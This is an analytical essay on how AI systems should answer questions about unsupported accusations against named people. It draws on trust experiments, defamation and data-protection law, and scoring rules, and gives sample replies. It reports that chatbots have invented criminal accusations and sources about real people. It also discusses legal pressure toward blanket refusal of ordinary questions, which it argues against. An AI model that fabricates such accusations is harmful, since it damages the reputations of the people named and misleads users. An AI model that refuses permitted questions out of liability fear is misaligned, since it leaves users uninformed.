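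People who saw "It's unclear" more often thought that the AI had found conflicting or unreliable information, or that the question was hard in itself (51.5%, against 41.3% for "I'm not sure"). People who saw "I'm not sure" more often blamed the AI's own limitations (20.7% against 7.4%). When an accusation is unsupported, "It's unclear whether the minister took bribes" falsely suggests that there is evidence on both sides. "I couldn't find anything that supports this" presents the lack of evidence as a limit of the search.

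The people with no AI did best, partly because the AI was so often wrong. They used their own internet searches for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% among people who saw unhedged AI answers. A voter who gets a confident answer from a chatbot will probably not read the two regional newspaper articles that the chatbot couldn't open. Personal hedges helped somewhat. People searched for themselves on 34% of the questions where they saw one and 23% where they didn't.

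These hedges were spread over right and wrong answers at random. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of matching hedges to the model's internal confidence. Their 301 participants saw answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o gave to exam and trivia questions, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' usual explanations, people tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the exam questions and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They did better in a simulation that kept only the cases where "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" matched the model's internal confidence.

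Steyvers and colleagues found that participants trusted an answer more when it came with a long explanation than when they saw only a sentence of about nine words. But the longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. In comparisons of a right answer with a wrong one, participants had more confidence in the right one only 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the single sentence, compared with 50% for guessing.

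An attributed summary is usually the longest of the four answers, so readers may trust it most, whether or not it deserves that. It is less clear which part they would trust. Three sentences on the details of the alleged payment could make the bribe seem better documented, while three on the weakness of the sources could make it seem less so. Adding links is safer than adding text. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers in general, while sources made them rely less on wrong answers.

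### How audiences explain a refusal

People who notice that someone has avoided a question look for a reason. Clayman (2001), in *Answers and Evasions*, describes this in television news interviews. When a candidate for US president gave evasive answers about past drug use, reporters wrote story after story about what the evasion might mean.

Readers have less reason to suspect hidden guilt when a chatbot declines to discuss the minister than when a politician dodges a question about their own past, because the chatbot has nothing to lose by answering. When *I'm Not Sure, But…* asked people why the AI expressed doubt, most said that it couldn't answer the question, but a few thought that it wanted to avoid liability or had instructions not to give medical advice. A user who explains a refusal in one of these ways will think no worse of the minister, unlike one who thinks that the system must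 have found something.

### Predictions for the four answers

The experiments with AI used medical, exam and trivia questions, so none of the predictions below comes from a test on accusations against a person. "Tested with AI" means that people responded to an AI's answers on one of those subjects.

| Answer | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Readers supply their own reason, and some suspect hidden information | Carried over from news interviews |
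| No-reports answer | Some readers later forget the "no" | Carried over from short descriptions of people |
| No-reports answer | "I couldn't find" makes readers more cautious than "it's unclear" | Tested with AI |
| Attributed summary | Readers doubt the claim but still think worse of the person | Carried over from headlines |
| Attributed summary | A longer answer gains trust without earning it | Tested with AI |
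| Attributed summary | Links reduce reliance on wrong answers | Tested with AI |
| Base-rate answer | Readers agree more on what "4 of 200" means than on "unlikely" | Carried over from climate reports |
| Base-rate answer | Readers ignore the rate if a vivid story comes with it | Carried over from personality sketches |

The prediction about summaries is the most worrying for the minister, but mainly when the system mentions the rumour first. This is because a user who asks about the rumour has already formed an impression.

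The experiments favour the no-reports answer over a bare refusal for users who have heard the rumour, because it gives them a reason to doubt what they heard. For users who haven't, it can introduce the rumour and make them think worse of the person, much as Wegner's denials did.

A developer could test this by showing participants the four answers about an invented minister, telling half the participants the rumour beforehand, and following up two days later. The developer should ask separately whether participants think the minister took the money and how much they trust the minister. If the developer asked only the first question, an answer that corrected the belief but damaged the minister's reputation would look like a success.

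## What defamation and data protection law penalize

An answer can make readers think worse of the minister without giving the minister a legal claim. Courts ask narrower questions than psychologists do, such as what the answer stated as fact, who read it, and whether the company behind the AI should have known better. In Europe, data protection law also requires companies to keep personal information accurate. Few courts have applied either kind of law to AI answers, and most of their rulings are preliminary or open to appeal.

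### What a person has to prove

According to *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, someone suing for defamation in the United States must show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them to somebody else, was at fault in doing so, and harmed their reputation. One reader is enough for publication, so a private chat can count if a court treats the AI company as the speaker.

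The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. Since the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in New York Times v. Sullivan, public officials have had to prove "actual malice", and the Court later extended the rule to other public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, regardless of any spite. Recklessness requires serious doubts about the statement's truth, not just carelessness. The minister would have to prove actual malice, while in most states the piano teacher would only have to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

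The actual malice test is awkward to apply to a chatbot. Quinn Emanuel finds it implausible that a model predicting the next word "knew" a sentence was false or had doubts about it. In practice, courts look at what the company's staff knew.

English law is harder on publishers. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a claimant must show that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation, but does not have to prove that it was false or that anyone was careless.

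| | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove whether the claim is true? | Usually the person suing | The defendant |
| Must the person suing prove fault? | Yes: actual malice for public figures, usually negligence for others | No, but some defences depend on how the publisher behaved |
| Harm | Rules vary by state, and some states presume harm from certain accusations | Serious harm, actual or likely |

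The minister could therefore have to prove in an American court that no bribe was ever paid, which is nearly impossible, whereas in an English court the AI company would have to prove that the minister took one.

### Repeating what someone else said

Under the repetition rule, a person who repeats a false accusation is treated as if they had made it. If a system writes that "anonymous accounts say the minister took bribes", proving that the accounts said so is no defence. In the 1964 English case Lewis v Daily Telegraph, Lord Devlin explained that a speaker can't escape liability by putting "it is rumoured that" in front of a libel. American courts apply much the same rule. Without it, anyone could spread a made-up accusation without liability by crediting it to somebody else.

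What a publisher has to prove depends on what the words mean to an ordinary reader. English courts often sort accusations into three grades, known as Chase levels after a 2002 Court of Appeal case.

| Example | Likely meaning | What the publisher must prove |
|---|---|---|
| "The minister took money for the contract" | Guilt | The minister took the money |
| "Payments to the minister's company raise serious suspicions" | Reasonable grounds to suspect | Such grounds exist, usually because of something the minister did |
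| "Auditors should check how the minister awarded the contract" | Grounds to investigate | There was good reason for an investigation |

Rumours don't count as grounds for suspicion under the middle grade, however many there are. Under the repetition rule, the sentence "anonymous accounts allege that the minister took money" may carry the highest grade of meaning, as the accounts' own posts do.

The rest of the answer can lower the grade of guilt it suggests. English judges read a publication as a whole, and in a 1995 case the House of Lords refused to consider readers who had looked only at a headline and photographs. A summary might not suggest guilt at all if it immediately adds that the accounts have produced no document or witness and that most of the story consists of copies of one post. The word "alleged" by itself does very little to lower the grade.

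### Opinions and protected reports

Defamation law protects opinions more than statements of fact, especially when readers can see the facts behind them. "The ministry chose the most expensive bid and gave no reasons, which looks bad to me" lets readers judge for themselves, while "I think the minister took money" suggests that the speaker knows facts they haven't shared. The US Supreme Court held in 1990 that adding "in my opinion" doesn't protect a statement that implies false facts. The English defence of honest opinion also fails if the defendant didn't actually hold the opinion. It is unclear how a court would apply that requirement to a chatbot.

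Both countries also protect some reports of accusations, even false ones:

- Fair and accurate reports of court cases and many other official proceedings. A system could report that a prosecutor has charged the minister, and what the minister pleaded.
- Neutral reports of a public dispute. Some American courts protect an accurate, disinterested report of serious charges that a responsible and prominent organization makes against a public figure, but others have rejected this privilege. English courts protect similar reporting, which they call reportage, if the publisher doesn't adopt the accusation.
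- In England, statements on a matter of public interest, if the defendant reasonably believed that publishing them was in the public interest.

The bribery rumour fits none of these well. There is no court case, and the accusers are anonymous. The minister's office has denied the story, so an English judge might consider the dispute worth reporting. But the AI company would still have to show a reasonable belief that publishing was in the public interest, which may be hard because nobody at the company read the answer before the user did.

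### Walters v. OpenAI

OpenAI won the first American AI defamation case in which a court gave detailed reasons. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and it falsely described a radio host as a defendant accused of financial misconduct. In May 2025, a Georgia judge granted OpenAI summary judgment, which decided the case without a trial. The judge had three independent reasons, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

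One reason was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had warned that it couldn't open the document and that the lawsuit came after its cutoff date. OpenAI's terms of use also warned of errors. The journalist had seen ChatGPT make things up before, had the real court papers, and found out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

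The judge also found that OpenAI was not at fault. The radio host argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make mistakes. The judge answered that this reasoning would make a developer liable for every error, no matter how careful it had been. The host offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and didn't rebut an expert who praised OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors. Finally, the host admitted suffering no harm.

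*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that suits of this kind will fail if warnings like OpenAI's are enough to defeat liability. But the ruling comes from a single trial court, and Haynes Boone considers the facts of the case unlikely to recur. A parent who asks about the piano teacher has no court papers to check the answer against, and may well believe it and act on it.

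### Starbuck v. Google

A Delaware judge refused on 24 July 2026 to dismiss a similar suit, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, which was at a much earlier stage (Adams, 2026). An activist is suing over 22 statements that Google's AI allegedly made between August and October 2025, many of them invented accusations of serious crimes.

On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the claim could succeed. Delaware requires only that success be possible.

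To show publication, the activist relied partly on an alleged response from Google's AI that it had given 2,843,917 users false statements about the activist. Google objected that the activist called the AI unreliable everywhere else but wanted the court to believe it here. The objection is a good one, but Adams accepted the allegation because rejecting it would have meant drawing an inference in Google's favour before anyone had gathered evidence. Two people had also approached the activist about responses they had received from Google's AI. Unlike the Georgia judge, Adams did not ask whether readers believed the statements, because Delaware law doesn't require it.

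Actual malice was harder to establish, because the activist must eventually prove that the particular people responsible for the statements knew they were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. The complaint describes public posts to Google executives from December 2023 onwards, and emails with an employee who tried to help and then resigned. It also describes two letters that reached Google's legal department on or around 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. The court did not see the letters, but Adams held that they *could* have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible, which was enough at this stage. The activist's allegations that the AI invented its sources and admitted to a deliberate bias also helped the activist's case.

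Google pointed to its warnings, as OpenAI had. Adams declined to consider them without evidence of what they said and which users saw them.

The ruling leaves nearly all the important questions undecided, including whether the AI made these statements, who read them and what Google's staff knew. At trial, the activist would need clear and convincing evidence of malice. Google assumed, for this motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory, so Adams didn't rule on that either. Claims Journal reported that Google could be liable for the output of its older chatbot, Bard, but the 22 statements date from after Google merged Bard into Gemini. The Bard episode matters mainly as evidence that Google had notice of the problem.

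The activist had earlier sued Meta over similar statements. That case settled in August 2025, so no court ruled on whether ignoring complaints amounts to malice. Meta reportedly agreed to hire the activist to advise on political bias in its AI.

Quinn Emanuel notes that courts traditionally judge fault at the time of publication, so a complaint made after a newspaper article runs doesn't show what the editor knew when publishing it. A chatbot, however, writes a new answer each time it is asked. If the minister's office sends the company an audit that refutes the bribery story, each later answer that repeats the story is arguably a new publication, made after the company was warned.

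### Readers who acted on a false answer

A solar company in Minnesota has stronger evidence of harm than the radio host had. In late 2024, its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had searched Google and read about a state lawsuit against the company, PPC Land reports. No such lawsuit existed. In March 2025, the company sued Google over its AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above search results.

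Unlike the journalist in Georgia, these readers believed what they read and acted on it. The overview also cited sources, which made it look reliable, though the company says they didn't support the claim. The company lost $24.7 million in 2024, according to a letter served with the complaint and reported by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had moved it to federal court too late. The judge did not decide whether Google had defamed anyone.

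True facts can add up to a false accusation. In another case, Microsoft's Bing combined the biographies of an aerospace educator and a man with an almost identical name who had serious criminal convictions, linking the two with the word "however". In October 2024, the court sent the dispute to private arbitration, so it may never lead to a public ruling.

### German courts and AI answers

German courts have been more willing to hold companies responsible. Their main rulings so far order companies to stop making a statement, and a claimant doesn't need to prove fault to get such an order.

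In the best-known case, Google's search box suggested adding the word "scam" to a publishing house's name. The AI Overview for that search presented the publisher as a scam, described dishonest practices, and advised customers on what to do. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich issued an interim injunction against Google (LG München I, 2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

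Under that theory, the overview was Google's own statement. Under German law, a search engine operator normally has to act on other people's pages only after someone has told it about an obvious violation. This overview went beyond those pages because it had its own wording, structure and assessments, and it connected companies that none of the linked pages connected. The court considered whether Google should have to check an overview only after a complaint, but didn't need to decide, because the publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form.

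Several of the court's findings bear on how an AI should word its answers.

- Links didn't protect Google. It argued that users could check the sources, but the court replied that the overview was complete in itself and gave readers no reason to check. If everyone knew that they had to verify every overview, it added, the feature would be much less useful.
- Hedges didn't either. One overview listed the features of an "alleged" scam, and another said only that there were "indications" of fraud. The injunction covers both.
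- Google had to show that the seriously damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. For a harmless claim, that the publisher worked with a debt collector, the burden stayed with the publisher, which lost on that point.
- The court refused to ban a conclusion that readers might merely draw for themselves. German law penalizes innuendo only if it conveys a factual claim that readers can hardly avoid inferring.

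The second of these is an imperfect warning about attributed summaries, because the overview restated complaints without disclosing that they came from unknown reviewers. The court did not have to decide the different case of a summary that identified its sources and explained their weakness.

Under the judgment, Google can rely on freedom of expression in principle, although ASIS International reports that the court denied AI statements any free speech protection. The court gave that freedom little weight here because an algorithm's output doesn't express anyone's conviction, and because the opinion in this output rested on false facts. Google said it would appeal.

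Eight months earlier, LG Hamburg (2025) had ordered Elon Musk's company xAI to stop spreading a false claim about a campaign group's funding, which its chatbot Grok had posted on X. The post cited a television news programme and unspecified parliamentary reports. The court rejected the idea that readers discount a statement because an AI wrote it. Grok describes its answers as based on facts, so readers may give them extra weight. xAI had a chance to defend the claim but offered no defence. *Campact v. XAI*, an English summary, explains that the court could hear the case because the post was in German and aimed at German users.

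A false statement can cause legal trouble even if it isn't an insult. In May 2026, an appeal court in Hamm ordered a cosmetic surgery clinic to stop its chatbot from crediting two of its doctors with specialist titles they didn't hold. Eckert (2026) notes in *Liability for AI* that the ruling isn't final.

In a trademark case, a German ruling went the other way. A Berlin court held in June 2026 that Google had not used a perfume maker's brands as its own when an AI answer described cheaper imitations. The answer stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to one of them. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) compares the two decisions and concludes that the risk grows as an answer departs from its sources and makes its own judgements. That seems right, but the Berlin case didn't concern a person's reputation, and an answer that summarises a false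 rumour faithfully still repeats it.

### The duty to be accurate

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. Britain has kept almost the same rule. A person can complain even if the error didn't damage their reputation and nobody else saw it.

Fortune (2025) reports that when a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that a court had convicted him of terrible crimes against his own family. Because the answer went to the man himself, he would have had to find someone else who had read it before he could sue for defamation.

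In March 2025, noyb, a European digital rights organization, complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection regulator. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model to stop such errors. Ireland's regulator has since taken over as lead authority, and the case was still pending 20 months after the complaint.

According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that the newer version can search the web. noyb agrees that ChatGPT no longer calls the man a criminal but says the false information remains in the system. A noyb lawyer said a "tiny" warning about mistakes "clearly isn't enough" (Dawn, 2025). noyb had already filed a complaint in Austria in 2024, arguing that OpenAI can't correct the answers ChatGPT invents.

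The disagreement is partly about whether only the model's answers have to be accurate or also whatever it has stored. A web search may fix the answers, but it would only hide a stored error, as ChatGPT's old filters on certain names did. A model doesn't store information in entries, so a developer can't look up the man's entry and correct it.

For unsupported claims, the duty of accuracy may be easier to meet than defamation law. A chatbot can accurately say that "an anonymous account accused the minister in March", if that happened, even when nobody knows whether the minister took bribes. But a true statement can still be unlawful, because the GDPR separately restricts the use of information about people's health and criminal offences. This strengthens the case for refusing to discuss the actress's illness. The GDPR also lets countries make exceptions for journalism, though it is uncertain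 whether a chatbot's answers could qualify. Companies can't rely on the regulation at all, as LG München I confirmed in the publisher's case.

### How exposed each answer is

The four answers carry different legal risks, and the wording can matter as much as the type of answer.

| Answer | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The same reply to every question of that kind | A reply that hints at what the system found |
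| No-reports answer | "I found no credible report", after a competent search | An answer that misses an acquittal, or that makes a named accuser sound like a liar |
| Base-rate answer | A rate for a large group, in reply to a general question | A percentage chance that this minister is corrupt |
| Attributed summary | A report of a criminal charge and the plea | "Multiple sources allege", when the sources are anonymous or invented |

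A refusal is the safest answer, because it asserts nothing about the minister. Some readers may suspect that it hides something, but a suspicion they can easily avoid doesn't meet the German test for innuendo. Refusing with "I can't discuss what I found about the minister" would be riskier.

Base rates are usually safe too, because a statement about a large group generally doesn't defame any one member. If a user asks about one minister, answering that "courts have convicted 4 of 200 ministers" gives that minister little to sue over. The risk rises when the system picks a small group. "Courts have convicted 3 of the 15 ministers who awarded road contracts" could sound like a reason to suspect the minister the user asked about.

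A no-reports answer can be wrong with little legal risk. Suppose a newspaper has published bank records showing the bribe, and the system misses the article. The answer misleads the voter badly, but it makes the minister look better, so the minister has no reason to sue. The voter would rarely have a claim either. The reporter might have one if the answer also said that anyone who professes to have proof is lying. Missing good news is more dangerous. A system that reports the charges against the minister and adds "I found no report of how the case ended" will do real damage if the court acquitted the minister a year ago.

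An attributed summary is the most exposed to liability because it has to state the accusation. In the United States, the minister would still have to prove actual malice. Admitting that there is no evidence could help the minister argue that the company doubted the story, but it also makes readers less likely to take the story as fact. In England, a private answer to one user who had already heard the rumour might not cause serious harm, but the same answer to thousands of people could. Invented sources are the worst case in any jurisdiction. Adams noted that they can support a finding of malice. The falsely credited source may also sue, as an Indian news agency did in 2024 when it took OpenAI to court over made-up material that ChatGPT had credited to it.

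The legal risk is greater in the piano teacher's case, because negligence is easier to prove than malice and few reporting defences cover an allegation of theft against a private person. The parent is also at risk. Quinn Emanuel warns that anyone who republishes an AI's falsehood may face a claim, and that the chat log will show what they asked and what the AI told them. If a parent had a chatbot draft a warning about the teacher, deleted its note that nothing supported the accusation, and sent the letter to every family, the log would show that the chatbot had told the parent the accusation was unsupported.

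### Does liability push developers toward refusal?

An AI company bears the legal cost of a false accusation but gains almost nothing from informing a voter well. Suppose, using invented figures, that each summary earns the company one cent and that one in ten million leads to a claim costing $1 million. The expected legal cost is then ten cents per summary, so the company loses money on average and would do better to refuse, even though nearly all the summaries harm nobody. ChatGPT has blocked certain names, probably after complaints about false statements, which fits this prediction.

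The Georgia judge said that under the radio host's theory, no developer could operate a model like ChatGPT. In Munich, Google argued that liability would make AI search impossible, but the court found that Google had neither explained nor substantiated this. The court observed that people can still search the web without AI Overviews.

The law largely protects careful attribution when the claim comes from a charge, court judgment or official finding, and in the United States the actual malice rule protects much of what people write about ministers. The law gives much less protection to attributed rumours from anonymous accounts, particularly in England and Germany. A company also has to argue its defence in court, and even if it wins, it may spend far more on lawyers than the answer was worth.

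I think the worry is sound for summaries, but it doesn't show that companies have to refuse to answer. "I found no credible report" carries hardly more legal risk than "I can't comment", and it gives the voter some information. The danger is that the legal risk is nearly as low when that answer is wrong. A company that thinks only about lawsuits has a strong reason to stop its system from inventing accusations and very little reason to make it better at finding true ones.

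LG München I expected Google to make a modest check. Google could have compared the overview with its cited pages, without contacting anyone, and seen that the first source listed did not mention the publisher.

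## Comparing the four answers on the same cases

A refusal, a no-reports answer, an attributed summary and a base rate can all be accurate, so a developer can't rank them by accuracy alone. The developer can instead compare how well they serve user understanding, meaning how close each answer brings the user's belief to the probability that the evidence supports.

Researchers already have a way to measure how an AI's answer changes what users believe. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people in the United States used a slider from 0% to 100% to rate how likely a claim was to be true, before and after reading an AI's answer. They also reported which side they thought the AI had taken. Some people's beliefs moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread it. A test of the four answers would also need to ask users what position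 they thought the AI had taken, since they may take "I found no credible report" for a denial.

### Scoring a belief

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score for weather forecasts that forecasters couldn't improve by predicting something other than what they expected. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance loses 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. (Brier added the losses for "rain" and "no rain" together, so the original figures are twice as large.)

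Suppose the evidence supports a probability p that a claim is true, and the user believes it with probability q after reading the answer. The user loses (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false, so the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term, p(1 − p), is the loss nobody can avoid without better evidence. The rest, (q − p)², is the user's excess loss, which the answer can change. An error of 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the loss, and an error of one point adds 0.0001.

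The excess loss is zero only when q equals p. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a score strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe.

Some attractive scores fail this test. *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (Olsson, 2011) uses a measure from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a person's score is their degree of belief in the true answer. Someone who is 80% sure of rain gets 0.8 if it rains. If an accusation is 40% likely to be true, users who believe it to exactly that degree get 0.52 on average, while users who are certain it is false get 0.6. Training a system on this measure would teach it to turn doubtful accusations into flat denials.

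Goldman is right, though, that a practice needs to be tested on many people and many cases. Olsson imagines a forecaster who always predicts rain and is therefore right on every wet day. Similarly, a system that called every accusation false would be right every time if its developer tested it only on false accusations.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, built a similar idea into training. They rewarded Llama 2 7B, a small model of that time, for writing text that let a reader make good forecasts. Its text led to better calibrated forecasts than text from versions trained only to be factual, even for biographies, which were not part of its training.

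### The minister and the piano teacher

After a search that finds nothing, p is about 1.1% for the minister and 4.9% for the piano teacher, as calculated earlier. The beliefs in the next table are illustrative, but experiments on wording suggest the direction in which each answer shifts readers' beliefs.

| Answer, and how the user takes it | Minister: belief | Excess loss | Piano teacher: belief | Excess loss |
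|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague summary, taken as innuendo | 15% | 0.019 | 15% | 0.010 |
| Refusal, taken as a hint | 14% | 0.017 | 14% | 0.0084 |
| Refusal, taken as a fixed rule | 5% | 0.0016 | 5% | almost 0 |
| Summary that explains how weak the sources are | 3% | 0.0004 | no sources to summarize | |
| No-reports answer, taken as "false" | 0% | 0.0001 | 0% | 0.0024 |
| No-reports answer that explains what silence shows | 2% | 0.0001 | 5% | almost 0 |
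| Base rate for a broad group | 2% | 0.0001 | 1% | 0.0015 |
| Base rate for a narrow group | 20% | 0.036 | no figures | |

Taking "no reports" to mean "false" hardly matters in the minister's case, but the excess loss is about twenty times as large in the piano teacher's. For a user who is certain that a claim is false, the excess loss is p², where p is the probability that the claim is true, and p is more than four times as high for the teacher.

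In the minister's case, base-rate answers are among both the best and the worst. "4 of 200" happens to leave the voter near the right figure, but "3 of 15" leaves the voter further off than innuendo does. Brier showed that a forecaster with no skill does best by giving the usual frequency of rain every day. In one set of ten forecasts, doing that would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale, where lower is better. The actual forecaster, who could tell some wet days from dry ones, scored 0.19. A base rate is therefore a good answer only when the system knows nothing else about the person.

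The refusal looks nearly perfect for the piano teacher only because the parent started at 5%. If gossip had already raised that to 40%, a refusal would leave it there, for a loss of 0.12. Band and colleagues similarly object to abstaining because it gives users no likelihoods to work with.

The comparison also depends on the choice of score. Band and colleagues used the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite loss to someone who is certain of something false. Suppose a voter reads "no reports" as "false" and ends at 0.1% instead of zero. Under the Brier score, that voter's excess loss is about a seventeenth of the loss of a voter whom a refusal leaves at 5%. Under the logarithmic score, it is about two-thirds (0.016 against 0.024). A developer worried about false certainty should calculate both scores.

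### What the score leaves out

Two users can hold the same belief for different reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), many philosophers think that understanding something requires grasping how its parts depend on one another, well enough to work out what would follow if one changed. A voter who believes that the minister is probably honest because a chatbot said so lacks that grasp, while one who knows that the accusers are anonymous and that newspapers would want the story has at least some of it.

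Philosophers disagree about whether one person can pass understanding to another just by telling them something. This seems easy when the listener already has the background. "Traffic" is enough to explain a late arrival to anyone who knows about roads. "Newspapers here watch ministers closely" should also be enough for most voters, but a user asking about a distant country may need more background.

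A developer could test whether users understand the evidence by asking what they would believe if ten more anonymous accounts repeated the story, or if a newspaper published a bank record. Users who understand the evidence should barely change their belief in the first case and change it a lot in the second. The developer can score their replies with the same squared gap. Asking users whether they feel well informed would be a poor test, because bad explanations, including conspiracy theories, can also produce that feeling.

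Those questions also test whether users can revise their beliefs when they get new evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a coin that has landed heads once in two tosses with one that has landed heads 20 times in 40. The best estimate of the chance of heads is 50% for both coins. If the next toss is heads, the estimate rises to 60% for the first coin and 51% for the second.

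Li and colleagues found that language models often lose track of this difference. Sixty-four earlier tosses should count for as much as 64 new ones. Across nine models, they counted for as much as 20 to 53 new ones when the model saw the full list, and 9 to 151 when it saw only the totals. When models wrote out the counts first, the range was 58 to 67. If the same is true of rumours, a chatbot that condenses a long conversation into "minister probably innocent" may later give that note far too much or too little weight. It would do better to record what it searched and what it couldn't open.

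The score also doesn't account for what users do with their beliefs. A voter who would switch parties only if the claim seemed at least 30% likely votes the same way whether they put it at 1%, 5% or 15%. A parent who would look for another teacher at 10% would do so after innuendo but not after a good answer. Gneiting and Raftery explain that the Brier score in effect gives equal weight to every such threshold from 0% to 100%. The logarithmic score gives extra weight to thresholds near the two ends, so it suits parents who would act on a 1% risk.

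### Adding the harm to the person

The Brier score penalizes an answer equally for leaving a user 10 points too suspicious or 10 points too trusting, but only the first error hurts the minister or the piano teacher. A developer who tried to correct this by adding a penalty of k times q, for all the suspicion an answer leaves, would reward deception. The penalty would be 0.049k for leaving a parent with an accurate belief about the piano teacher, and 0.0024 for leaving the parent wrongly certain of the teacher's innocence. If k were above 0.049, the system would score better by misleading the parent.

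It is safer to charge only for suspicion that the evidence doesn't justify. If q is higher than p, the cost becomes

(q − p)² + k(q − p)

and otherwise it stays at (q − p)². An accurate belief still costs nothing. With k at 0.1, 10 points of unjustified suspicion harm the person as much as they harm the user's understanding.

| Where the user ends up | Cost without harm | Cost with k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
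| Minister, 0% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Minister, 2% | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |
| Piano teacher, 0% | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |
| Piano teacher, 8% | 0.0010 | 0.0041 |

Suppose a parent takes a refusal as a faint hint that the claim is true and ends at 8%. If the harm is left out, this is better than reading a no-reports answer as "false", but it is worse once k passes about 0.043. In the minister's case, even a tiny k favours the voter who is slightly too trusting. That is a reason not to worry much when a voter over-reads a no-reports answer, but it doesn't justify having the system say "false", because a wrong denial would damage its credibility.

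The number of readers can also change the ranking. With k at 0.1, a careful summary that leaves the voter's estimate at 3% has a loss of 0.0023, and a refusal that leaves it at 5% has a loss of 0.0055. But suppose the voter shares the summary with people who had never heard the rumour and would otherwise have had about the right estimate. If each of them also ends at 3%, each adds 0.0023 to the loss, and the summary becomes the worse answer once it reaches two of them. Sharing the refusal adds no loss if the refusal doesn't mention bribes.

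No experiment can settle the value of k, because it depends on how much weight a stranger's reputation should get relative to a user's understanding. There is a good case for setting k higher for private people like the piano teacher.

### A viral rumour about a mayor

A post with two million views accuses a mayor of falsely claiming to have a law degree. Its only evidence is that the mayor's name is missing from a graduation programme.

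> I found no credible report that the mayor's degree is fake. The earliest version of the claim I found is a post from Tuesday, which points out that the mayor isn't in the university's 1998 graduation programme. The programme lists only people who attended the ceremony. The mayor's office says the degree is real but hasn't published a certificate. The university can confirm who graduated, and I found no sign that a reporter has asked.

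This answer combines a no-reports answer with an attributed summary. The user learns from the last sentence what would settle the matter, and so will know how to interpret the university's reply.

The system should look for a published fact-check and read it carefully before answering. The British fact-checking organization Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims and fake content circulating online. Several models responded with misinformation, in some cases on subjects Full Fact had already published articles about.

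### A private person

A user gives a colleague's name and asks whether the colleague is having an affair.

> I don't answer questions about whether a private person is having an affair, and I haven't searched for anything. I'd give the same reply about anyone. If something at work is causing you a problem, I can help you decide what to do if you tell me what happened.

A plain refusal is best here. Nobody publishes reliable reports about office affairs, so a search would tell the user almost nothing, and a national rate of infidelity would attach a number to the colleague without being evidence about that person. The system has no likelihoods worth giving, so the objection that a refusal leaves them out has little force. The parent's question about the piano teacher is different because it concerns conduct at work and the parent has to decide about a child's lessons.

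### A premise the user invented

A user writes, "Explain why our swimming club's treasurer stole the prize money." The user just made up the accusation to see what the AI would say.

> I can't explain that, because I found nothing to suggest it happened. If something in the club's accounts looks wrong, you could ask the committee to check them. If you want a funny story about missing prize money, I can write one about an invented club.

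The system can't tell whether the user is joking, testing it or reporting a real suspicion, so the answer has to suit all three. It is a no-reports answer with two offers of help. It avoids words like "rumour" and "allegation", which would suggest that other people had accused the treasurer too.

### An event an hour old

At 3 p.m., someone posts a video of police officers walking beside a senator outside a courthouse. At 4 p.m., a user asks whether the police have arrested the senator.

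> As of 4.05 p.m., I've found no report of an arrest from the police, the court or a news agency. A video posted at 3 p.m. shows officers walking beside the senator, but I can't tell from it why they were there. It's too soon for the lack of reports to mean much. The police here usually confirm arrests the same day, so it's worth checking again this evening.

Suppose the video makes an arrest 30% likely, and that a real arrest has a 10% chance of reaching the news within an hour and a 90% chance by the evening. Ignoring false reports, a search that finds no reports lowers the estimate to 28% at 4 p.m. and to 4% in the evening. A user who takes "no reports" to mean "false" has an excess loss of 0.077 in the afternoon and 0.0017 in the evening. The time and the warning matter most in this answer, and the system should keep both even if it has to cut the description of the video.

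### A denied accusation under investigation

A former assistant has complained to a parliament's ethics commissioner that a member failed to declare a paid job. The commissioner is investigating, and the member denies the allegation.

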